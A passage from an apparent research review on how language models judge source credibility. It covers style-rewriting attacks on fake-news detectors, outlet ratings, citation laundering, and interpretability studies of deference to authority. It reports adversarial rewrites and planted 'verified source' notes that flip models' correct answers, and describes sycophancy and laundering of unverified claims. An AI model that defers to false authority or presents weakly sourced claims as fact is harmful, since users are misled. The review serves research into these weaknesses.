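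Fake-news researchers have tested style more directly, by rewriting an article and checking whether a detector's classification changes. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The house style of the rewritten articles is a forged cue to their origin. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of news and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed fakes and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

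| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned to detect fake news | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, no special training | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, no special training | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

Wu and colleagues explain that existing detectors had learned from real news by trustworthy outlets and fake news by unreliable ones, so an outlet's style was a useful clue until someone changed it. Such training cannot fully explain the drop in performance, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not have it and their performance often fell further.

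The attack changes both real and fake articles, so it doesn't show which disguise causes the errors. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) come closer to an answer in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They tested three small, older models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families without fine-tuning. Under the strongest attack, Llama's accuracy on LUN fell from 86.9% to 37.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models' confidence stayed at around 95% on LUN, so a system that sent only uncertain cases to a human would have missed most of the errors.

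Singh and colleagues then compared articles with versions rewritten in four general tones. Objective and neutral rewrites did little harm. Sensational and emotional ones cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level and made the models much more overconfident.

Llama's score also depended on which tabloid the real news imitated. On LUN, it scored about 37% with the *National Enquirer* and 59% with *The Sun*, with the fake news imitating CNN or the *New York Times* in both cases. Together, these results suggest that the models failed mostly by rejecting true stories that read like tabloid news, and less by accepting false ones that read like the *New York Times*. Singh and colleagues didn't report errors for real and fake articles separately, so this is an inference. Some of the rejections may be sensible, since a language model asked to imitate a tabloid may exaggerate the facts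 as well as the tone.

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) extends the attack from publishers' styles to sentiment. *MANTIS* (2026) also extends it, treating writing style, emotion and the way a story is framed for sharing as separate weaknesses. It shows that altering any one of them can change a detector's label from fake to real while the core claim stays the same, so sober prose can still help a fake story avoid detection.

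Style would deserve this much weight only if it indicated whether a text was true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which stylistic features distinguished extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but identified fake news poorly (F1 of 0.46). Gururangan and colleagues' quality filter also did poorly at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

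### Why the results differ

Recent models still respond to tone in some tasks. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to sound more or less confident, with the same methods and results. They also made versions with features typical of native or non-native English. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the papers. Confident versions consistently scored better than cautious ones. The type of English mattered much less, and its effect varied between models.

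The researchers conclude that the models reward confident rhetoric but, judging by their word counts, the models may instead be penalising caution. Hedges such as "may" and "appears" occurred 1.5 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.8 times in the confident versions and 13.6 times in the cautious ones. The confident versions were therefore much closer to ordinary papers than the cautious ones were. Heavy hedging can also change what a paper claims, so a lower score may not be a response to style alone.

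| Task | Strong effect | Weak or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two web passages | Relevance to the question | References; objective, technical or confident wording |
| Combining four short messages | Description of a suitable method | Unsuitable jargon |
| Judging whether news is real | Sensational or emotional tone | Objective or neutral tone |
| Reviewing research papers | Confident versus heavily hedged wording | Native versus non-native English |

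The news and peer-review results may have the same simple explanation. News is normally neutral and these papers normally contain few hedges, so making a text more neutral or less hedged changes little, while making it less neutral or more hedged makes it look suspect. If so, formal writing mostly protects a text from distrust and adds little trust.

The workplace messages seem to contradict this, but the description of a method there is more than a matter of tone. It claims that the analyst examined 2,400 accounts, in a thread where nobody else gives any evidence. Wan and colleagues' passages already contained several hundred words of argument, and their editing instructions said not to alter the content. A reference added to such a passage has much less to contribute. (The preference for newspaper prose that Li and colleagues found after fine-tuning is different again, because it concerns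 which facts a model stores.)

The age of the models could also explain part of the gap between 2024 and 2026, but the tasks changed along with the models. Repeating Wan and colleagues' edits on current models would separate the two effects.

Pradhan and Goley provide one comparison within a single family, testing OLMo at successive stages of training. Compared with a bare claim, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.61 after the first round of fine-tuning, 0.50 after preference training and 0.67 after further training on problems with checkable answers. Preference training therefore didn't create this effect in OLMo, although it remains a possible cause of other effects. The gap between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 at the start and only 0.06 at the end, so training that rewards correct answers did little to make the model check the numbers it received.

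Greater ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models either. When reviewing the message alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time, as Opus and Sonnet did. In the thread, the impossible interval still gave the analyst about 60% of the extra influence over Haiku that a valid interval would have given, but no extra influence over Opus or Sonnet.

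## Recognising a reliable source without acting on it

In the workplace threads, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave weight to a statistic that it could easily recognise as impossible when it read the message alone. Similarly, a model can judge sources well when asked but barely use that judgment when deciding what to believe.

### Ratings from a web address

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only the address of a news site, such as reuters.com, and asked them to rate its credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no information about it. The 2025 version covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with a scale that combines six sets of expert ratings.

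All the models declined to rate obscure sites more often than popular ones, and within each family the larger models declined more often. Declining is usually the better response. In a check of 200 sites, smaller models tended to make more plain errors, such as rating a site they had failed to identify. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

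On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's. If the models disagreed with the experts for unrelated reasons, any two models would correlate at only about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The models must therefore share many of their disagreements with the experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise what their training text says about an outlet, and that different developers use much of the same text. If so, asking a second model is a poor check on the first, and someone could sway them all by publishing fake reviews of news sites.

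Some of the shared disagreement with the experts is political. For 2,683 sites whose audience's political leaning was known, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from each model's. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more favourably than right-leaning ones. When the prompt told them to identify as Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites, so a model's rating of an outlet can change with the prompt.

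### Models, experts and lay readers

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked whether models also reach their ratings the way people do. Six models read the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and classified each as reliable or unreliable. The expert labels came from NewsGuard, whose staff rate news sites against set criteria.

The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate for reliable outlets: GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. Right-leaning reliable outlets were rejected more often. Some of these rejections may be due to missing information, since a homepage seldom shows who owns an outlet or how it handles corrections.

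To compare procedures, Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian speakers without training in judging credibility follow the same steps as a team of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, scored the outlet on each criterion and gave a verdict. The comparison covers 27 Italian outlets.

People and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparency about ownership highly, while people often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but also many that it rated reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that people called reliable.

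### The evidence for word association

Loru and colleagues conclude that models may rely on word associations and statistical regularities instead of reasoning about context. They call the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. In Scientific American, a member of the team says more flatly that models correlate where humans judge.

Much of the evidence consists of keywords that the models supplied with each verdict. They listed terms such as "transparency" and "local news" for reliable outlets, and "conspiracy", "deep state" and "trump" for unreliable ones. But an earlier version of the paper, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives the full prompt, which asked for the rating first and then for keywords to justify it. The keywords may be a rationalisation, like the reasons that GPT-4o gave as a judge without mentioning the labels that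 had influenced it. A careful human reader would probably also list "conspiracy" for a page promoting conspiracy theories.

The models also did nearly as well without reading the page. With only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it saw the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, compared with 0.79. This suggests that the models mostly weren't evaluating the content, but the result is also hard to explain by word association, because an address contains hardly any words. The simpler explanation is that the models remember the outlet's reputation. A person who knows Reuters could also reasonably rate it without opening the site.

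Both people and models favoured accuracy when ranking the criteria. Loru and colleagues interpret this preference as a sign of deliberation in people and as a learned pattern in models. But the data don't show that the people deliberated more, because they gave only rankings, scores and verdicts, while the agents also wrote assessments that quoted the pages. Among the other criteria, people paid more attention to style than the agents did.

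A direct test of word association would hide the outlet's name and replace loaded words with neutral ones while leaving the reporting intact. The experiments with rewritten news come closer to this, and in them a sensational tone changed the models' verdicts. So word association is a plausible part of how models judge news, but reputation and ordinary reading explain the homepage ratings about as well.

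### From a rating to a change of mind

An accurate rating of a source matters only if it affects the model's answers. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. Each model first gave its own answer. The researchers then told it that a named news outlet had given a figure, which was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again. They used 132 real outlets, which varied separately in popularity and reliability.

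When two outlets gave the same figure for the same question, a sensible reader would move further towards it if it came from the more reliable outlet. The models did so in 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The size of the change correlated slightly more with popularity (0.07) than with reliability (0.03), though both correlations are tiny. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and away from false ones, but no better at telling outlets apart.

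Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each outlet before answering again, which separates two possible failures:

| Relation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of an outlet and the outlet's expert score | 0.41 |
| Model's rating of an outlet and how far the model moved | 0.46 |
| Outlet's expert score and how far the model moved | 0.089 |

The models misjudged outlets to some extent and applied their own ratings only loosely. If an outlet's reliability affected a model only through its rating, the correlation between reliability and how far the model moved would be about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, which is already weak. The measured correlation was half that. One possible reason is that the models seem to have rated each outlet with its claim in view. An absurd number in the claim would then both lower the rating and make the model move less, so the models would appear to follow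 their ratings more closely than they did.

### Swapping two track records

Models may make better use of a source's reliability when the prompt states it, because they don't have to recall the outlet's reputation. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models, sending each model 24,000 separate requests.

Suppose one observer reports that a key is in the office, and another reports that it is in the workshop. One has the record of seven confirmed reports out of eight, the other the record of four, and the researchers swap the two. The model names the better observer in one request and says where the key is in another. The effect of the swap is:

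swap effect = share choosing the workshop when its observer has the better record − share choosing it when its observer has the worse record

A model that always follows the better record has an effect of 100 points, and one that ignores the records has an effect of 0. If the records reflect the observers' true accuracy, the odds favour the better observer by (7/8 ÷ 1/8) ÷ (4/8 ÷ 4/8) = 7 to 1. Eight reports are a small sample, so the real odds are probably lower, but always following the better record is still good judgment here because nothing else favours either answer.

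The table shows the eight models that named the better source at least 98% of the time in the 300 most tightly matched scenarios. The last three columns give the change in the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Names the better source | Track records swapped | Event time changed | Text order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
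| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol recognised the better source almost equally well. When the records changed places, GPT-6 Sol changed its answer in every scenario and Qwen3.8-27B in none. Occasional failures to recognise the better source can't explain such small effects. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times, the effect was still 0.7 points.

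However, the recognition test may be easier than it looks. When both sources had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B almost never recognised the tie, and in a separate test it recalled both records exactly only 36% of the time. Of the twelve models with published results on ties, only Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol recognised nearly every tie, and they also had the largest swap effects. A model that only picks the larger number when told to compare may have less of a judgment about reliability to apply.

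The contrast also has a less interesting possible cause. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with extended reasoning turned off, but ran GPT-6 Sol and the other commercial models with their developers' own settings. Some of the gap may therefore reflect time to reason. And since the test records only the final choice, an effect of zero could hide a change in probability too small to tip the answer. Neither point undermines the finding that recognition and influence can separate, but both make it harder to say why. (Different prompts raised the swap effect considerably in two of the Qwen models, so the gap isn't a fixed property of a model.)

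### Independent evidence, timing and order

The order of the reports carries no information about where the key is, yet Qwen3.5-27B favoured whichever report came last by 44 points, which the table shows with a minus sign. InternVL3.5-14B, a smaller model, favoured the first by 39 points. The time of an observation is good evidence, because someone who saw the key at noon knows more about where it is at two o'clock than someone who saw it at eight that morning. All the models in the table responded to the time of observation.

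Zhang and colleagues also varied how much separate evidence supported an answer. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same original record, and then gave the second speaker a separate record. Each column shows the change from the previous step in percentage points.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
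| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All five models responded most to separate evidence, as they should. They did better than the models in Schuster and colleagues' tables, where a second copy from the same user moved models by 30 points. These scenarios state who saw what and who only passed it on, which probably helps.

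The effect of independence also depends on what else is in the scenario. When Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with track record and the clarity of the evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. Track record changed them by 94 points, which may have left little room for independence to have an effect. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with independence changing its choices by 70 points and track record by 11.

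### Who reported it first

Web pages rarely indicate that they are repeating someone else's claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models that answer research questions trace a claim to its origin. In one scenario, several pages say that the fictional place Veramoor was founded in 1204, but the chain of citations ends at an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. A model "launders" the claim if it presents the date as established fact.

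Across 100 such scenarios, seven of the twelve models laundered 29% to 96% of the claims, and the other five laundered 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims that rested on independent primary records, so they weren't just cautious. When one of the pages carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single source, no model laundered more than 4%.

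A model could still have a low rate because it responded to the forum writer's admission rather than to the structure of the citations. Jiao, Liao and Sun therefore wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages traced back to either one origin or two.

| Model | Launders in the first test | Calls the claim established, one shared origin | Calls the claim established, two origins |
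|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the citations alone. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the first test because the origin's own wording revealed the answer. A model that accepts the claim in both versions might still have detected the citations, if one origin is enough to meet its standard for calling a claim established.

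There is evidence, though, that some models understood the citations but didn't use them. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the origins in 91 of the 100 shared-origin cases, but in its ordinary answers it called the claim established in 89 of the same 100. It must therefore have done both in at least 80 cases.

The judgment can also be lost when one model passes its work to another. GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of the 100 original scenarios as weakly sourced. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers still called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut this to 3. But the answering models also followed labels that were wrong. When a deliberately weak model supplied the labels, they accepted 159 of the 164 claims it wrongly labelled independent and none of the 236 it labelled correctly.

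### Why ratings predict so little

When a model is asked for a rating, the source is the only thing it has to consider. When it answers an ordinary question, the order of the text, the number of pages that agree and the model's prior beliefs can also affect the answer. This would explain why models often stated stronger preferences between invented sources than they acted on. A label can also change a rating without changing any decision. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it carried their own name instead of another model's, but they corrected every wrong answer under both labels in the comparison that kept the content identical. The evidence against those answers may have been strong enough to override the label.

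A single rating per outlet is also too coarse to guide a model well. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a central limit of such ratings is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. The seminar papers are an example, since the *New England Journal of Medicine* is an authority on health but not on computer vision. The right weight for a source also depends on the model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same source can help a model that knows little about a subject and harm one that knows more. A model could rate every outlet exactly as NewsGuard does and still defer to a good newspaper on a question the model could answer better itself.

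The models differ too much for an average to be informative. The mean swap effect across the eight models in the track-record table is 38 points, but only Claude Opus 4.7 is close to that figure. The models' ranking also changes with the cue. GPT-5.4 was among the least sensitive to track records but the most sensitive to independent evidence.

Some of these differences recur across experiments. When Ravikiran and Vohra attributed a wrong answer to a source with a stated accuracy, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 32B reacted little to the accuracy figure, much as GPT-5.4 and the newer Qwen models hardly reacted to track records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded partially, as Claude Opus 4.7 did to the swap. Sonnet adopted the wrong answer about 2% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20% or 50%, and 20% of the time when it was 90%. Sensitivity to a stated record may therefore be a fairly stable trait of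 a model family, though two experiments with mostly different models are thin evidence.

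## Where source credibility sits inside the network

If a model identifies the more reliable source but doesn't use it when answering, the information about the source must lose its influence somewhere between the text and the answer. Researchers look for where this happens by reading and altering the numbers a model computes as it processes a text.

### Layers, activations and three tests

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images as well as text, has 28 layers, and each list contains 3,584 numbers. Each layer adjusts the lists, partly by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the next word. A publisher's name can therefore change a one-word answer only if information about it reaches that final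 token.

A *direction* is a pattern in which many of these numbers rise and fall together in fixed proportions. Researchers use three main tests to look for directions that correspond to a property, such as whether a statement is true.

| Test | What researchers do | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train a simple classifier to read a property from the activations | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
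| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run into another | The copied activations are enough to change the answer | Which part of their contents did so |
| Direction removal | Delete the part of the activations along one direction | The behaviour depends on that part | Whether that part represents what its name suggests |

### Swapping the masthead

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of six bland news articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a railway, and put one of eight outlets' names at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and subtracted the model's internal score for "No" from its score for "Yes". The result is in log-odds, which convert to a probability like this:

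probability of "Yes" = e^score ÷ (1 + e^score)

A score of 0 means 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7.

| Masthead | Score | Probability of "Yes" | Media Bias/Fact Check rating (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 6.32 | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| Reuters | 5.80 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| *The Guardian* | 4.42 | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| BBC | 3.91 | 98.0% | 2.1 |
| *Daily Mail* | 1.48 | 81% | 7.1 |
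| *Daily Mirror* | 1.06 | 74% | 6.0 |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | 34% | 5.0 |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | 1% | 8.0 |

The scores span 10.91 points, which multiplies the odds by about 55,000 and takes the same article from an almost certain "No" to an almost certain "Yes". The size of the effect depends on the wording of the question. With four other wordings, the span was between 3.3 and 4.6 points, which still multiplies the odds by 27 to 98.

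The model's order correlates at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Most of the agreement comes from ranking the four better-rated outlets above the four tabloids. Doing this and ordering the outlets within each group at random would give an average correlation of 0.76. The model ranks the three British tabloids in the reverse of the website's order.

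The layout also varied with the masthead, as the better-rated outlets appeared on a broadsheet layout and the others on a tabloid layout. Without any masthead, the two layouts scored 0.41 and −0.58, so layout probably accounts for about one point of the range. Logos alone produced a range of 7.08 points, so the effect doesn't need readable text. It also appeared in screenshots of seven real news sites.

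### The outlet against the evidence

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One version attributed the facts to named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language.

| Masthead | Well-sourced version | Badly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Better-rated outlets | 4.87 (99%) | 1.58 (83%) |
| Tabloids | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1.5%) |

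On average, changing the group of outlets moves the score by 5.83 points and changing the version moves it by 3.25. The outlet therefore affects the score about 1.8 times as much as the content does (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.4).

When the researchers asked the model whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, its answers depended on which of the two versions it was given and hardly at all on the outlet. They conclude that the model can detect the evidence but still gives more weight to the outlet. However, their main question was about the news source, not the article. *The New York Times* is still a credible source after one badly sourced article, so a careful reader might also give the outlet more weight. The ratio also depends on how far apart the outlets are in reputation.

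Other cues had much less influence. In the same model, an address bar reading nytimes.com instead of infowars.com had about 1.5 times the effect of the content. The ratio was 0.06 for a byline naming the well-known journalist Bob Woodward instead of "a contributor", 0.10 for quoting a credentialed expert instead of an anonymous person, and 0.28 for a broadsheet layout instead of a social media page. The masthead outweighed the content in five of seven models, while bylines and quoted experts never did. Layout outweighed the content only in one small model, where layout's effect wasn't statistically significant.

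Bylines and experts may have mattered so little because the question was about the outlet, and neither reveals much about it. In multiple-choice tests, where experts endorsed the answer itself, they strongly influenced models.

### A perfect probe and a better test

To find where the model forms its judgment, Liao and Cao first trained a linear probe to separate the better-rated outlets from the tabloids. The probe was right every time at every layer, including the first. They attribute this to a shortcut in which the probe recognises the string of letters in each name and learns which names belong to which group. If so, the result does not show that the model judges an outlet's credibility as early as the first layer. As a check, they trained probes on labels assigned at random rather than by credibility, and these still averaged 64% accuracy.

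The probe may have used layout as a shortcut, as well as names. It also succeeded on outlets that the researchers had left out of its training, whose names it couldn't have memorised. It could have recognised the better-rated ones by their layout, because every better-rated outlet had the broadsheet design.

It is harder for a probe to predict the model's own score for an outlet that wasn't in the probe's training data. This probe did best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores. To test what the model uses, the researchers then patched activations. They copied those at the final token from a *Daily Mail* page into a run on a *National Enquirer* page. Both pages had the tabloid layout, so only the masthead differed.

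transfer = (score after copying − *Enquirer* score) ÷ (*Daily Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

| Layer | Transfer |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.54 |
| 21 | 0.85 |
| 24 | 0.90 |
| 28 (last) | 1.00 |

With the average scores above, a transfer of 0.85 raises the *Enquirer* from −4.59 to about 0.57, which turns "No" into "Yes".

Copying is bound to work near the end, where the activations at the final token almost completely determine the answer. The sharp rise at layers 19 to 21 is more informative because it shows when information about the outlet reaches the final token. It doesn't show where the model stores what it knows about the outlet. Earlier layers may have already worked out that information at the position of the masthead.

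Information about the article's sourcing reached the final token at the same layers as information about its outlet. Liao and Cao infer that outlet and content share one pathway, in which the outlet produces the larger signal. But patching copies everything at the final token, so two separate pathways that reach that token at the same depth would give the same result.

Their best evidence for a general representation of credibility comes from a single direction at layer 20, which they selected using the original eight outlets. Adding it to pages from *The New York Times* lowered the score by 3.63 points. It also lowered the scores of four reputable outlets outside the original eight, at 61% of the strength, so the direction isn't tied entirely to particular names.

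### A note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied deference to sources in text by giving eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, then repeating each question with a note endorsing the wrong one. If the question was which planet has a moon called Ophelia, the note would read "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn" (the correct answer is Uranus).

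The note flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 were at the bottom of that range, and Grok-4.20 was at the top. In Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note flipped only 0.6%.

Weaker wording had less effect. Gemma 4 answered wrongly about 13% of the time when the wrong answer was attributed to "one source" and 67% of the time when the source was described as verified. The difference in wording may not explain the whole gap, because the weaker note also included the correct answer in order to reject it.

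The researchers compared the verified source with a user who claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. In Grok-4.20, the source raised the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user raised it by 0.8. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the increases were 79.3 and 20.8 points. Qwen3.5 and two OLMo models responded more similarly to the two.

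### Fitting and removing a direction

To find a direction for this behaviour, Kumar and Chopra averaged each model's activations under three conditions: no note (N), a note endorsing the correct answer (C) and a note endorsing the wrong answer (W).

direction = [(C − N) + (W − N)] ÷ length of [(C − N) + (W − N)]

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages N = (1, 1), C = (4, 6) and W = (4, 4). The shifts from N to C and from N to W are (3, 5) and (3, 3). Their sum, (6, 8), has length 10, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Because this direction combines endorsements of correct and wrong answers, it represents the presence of an endorsement more than whether the endorsed answer is wrong.

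Removing the direction deletes the part of the activations that lies along it:

new activations = old activations − (old activations · direction) × direction

If the old activations are (10, 5), their dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 10 times the direction gives the new activations, (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3), which have no component along the direction.

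The researchers also added the direction to questions without a note. At the most effective settings, this flipped 59% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 33% in GPT-OSS, 19% in OLMo-2 and 16% in Qwen3.5. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction can therefore change answers, but the change is less clearly deference, because nothing in these prompts endorsed either option. The direction may partly weaken the model's preference for its own answer.

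### Telling sources from users

A direction that represented agreement with anybody would affect the model's agreement with sources and users alike. To test this, Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction to wrong answers from a source and another to wrong answers from a user, then removed each direction on both kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model agreed with the wrong answer.

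| Model | Source direction removed, source prompts | Source direction removed, user prompts | User direction removed, source prompts | User direction removed, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | −65.9 | −46.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In the first three models, each direction mostly affected the cue it was fitted to. The separation was only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

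The two directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) of 0.90 to 0.995 at the layers in the table. In GPT-OSS, where the similarity is 0.995, removing one direction leaves only about a tenth of the other's length, yet removing the source direction made the model slightly more likely to agree with users. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation, that both directions mostly encode that someone has endorsed an answer, with a small remainder for who it was. If they are right, that remainder has a surprisingly large effect.

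The source and user prompts also differed in wording and position, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They isolated the difference between the two cues, subtracted what the endorsements had in common, and added the result to the note's activations without changing its text. Shifting a source's note towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two cues in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1. The opposite shift raised agreement with users. The results held at nearby layers and with three wordings.

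That supports the claim that these models represent who is speaking and use that information. But the notes in the main wording said either "a verified expert source" or just "the user", so the shift may reflect claimed expertise as well as the speaker's role.

### Where the directions failed

OLMo-2 and Gemma 4 didn't fit the account. As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction for the model's general assistant persona. In OLMo-2, this reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did, so they can't attribute the effect in that model to deference to sources. In the other three models, the same control did almost nothing.

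Gemma 4 followed the verified source in 63% of the cases it had answered correctly without the note, but its fitted direction had little effect on its answers. Removing the direction lowered agreement with wrong sources from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it flipped 10.6% of correct answers in one run and 1.7% in a repeat of the test. Gemma's activations still moved further along the direction as the note's wording grew stronger. The direction therefore tracked how authoritative the note sounded but didn't control whether the model followed it, a difference that a probe alone can't detect.

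### A doctor's hint and a user's expertise

Averaging failed in another study, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), which tested three models on medical exam questions with a wrong hint from a student, a resident or a physician. The physician's hint cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from roughly 60% to 15%, and hints from lower ranks reduced accuracy less.

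For each question, the researchers recorded how the physician's hint changed the activations at the final token, then added that change to the activations for the same question without the hint. Adding the change reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips. Adding the average change across questions reproduced no more than 7%, about the same as adding a random direction. They conclude that the authority signal is tied to the content of each question.

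This result is compatible with Kumar and Chopra's success with averages. Late in the network, the change for a single question probably includes the hinted letter itself, so adding "answer B" will produce B. Averaging over questions with different hinted letters cancels the letters out. Kumar and Chopra fitted some of their directions to the words of the note. Their strongest evidence comes from removing directions, which Joswin and colleagues didn't try.

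Joswin and colleagues also claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer. They trained probes on prompts without hints to read the correct letter. On questions where the hint had flipped the model's answer, Gemma 2's probes fell from above 90% accuracy to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But when a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so the probes may have learned to read the model's upcoming answer instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that a truth probe fitted only where a model complies can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, and can fail while the truth is still readable. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, the model worked out the correct physiology and then chose the option that contradicted it.

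Expertise matters much less when users claim it for themselves. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users state a wrong answer while describing themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. Seven models agreed 63.7% of the time on average when the user claimed no particular expertise, and the claimed level changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. The internal activations for the three levels largely overlapped. Llama 3.1 8B was in both studies, so the same model can respond strongly to a physician's rank and hardly at all to a user's claimed expertise. The position of the cue may contribute to this difference, because Wang and colleagues put it before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after.

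### Do truth probes respond to style or source?

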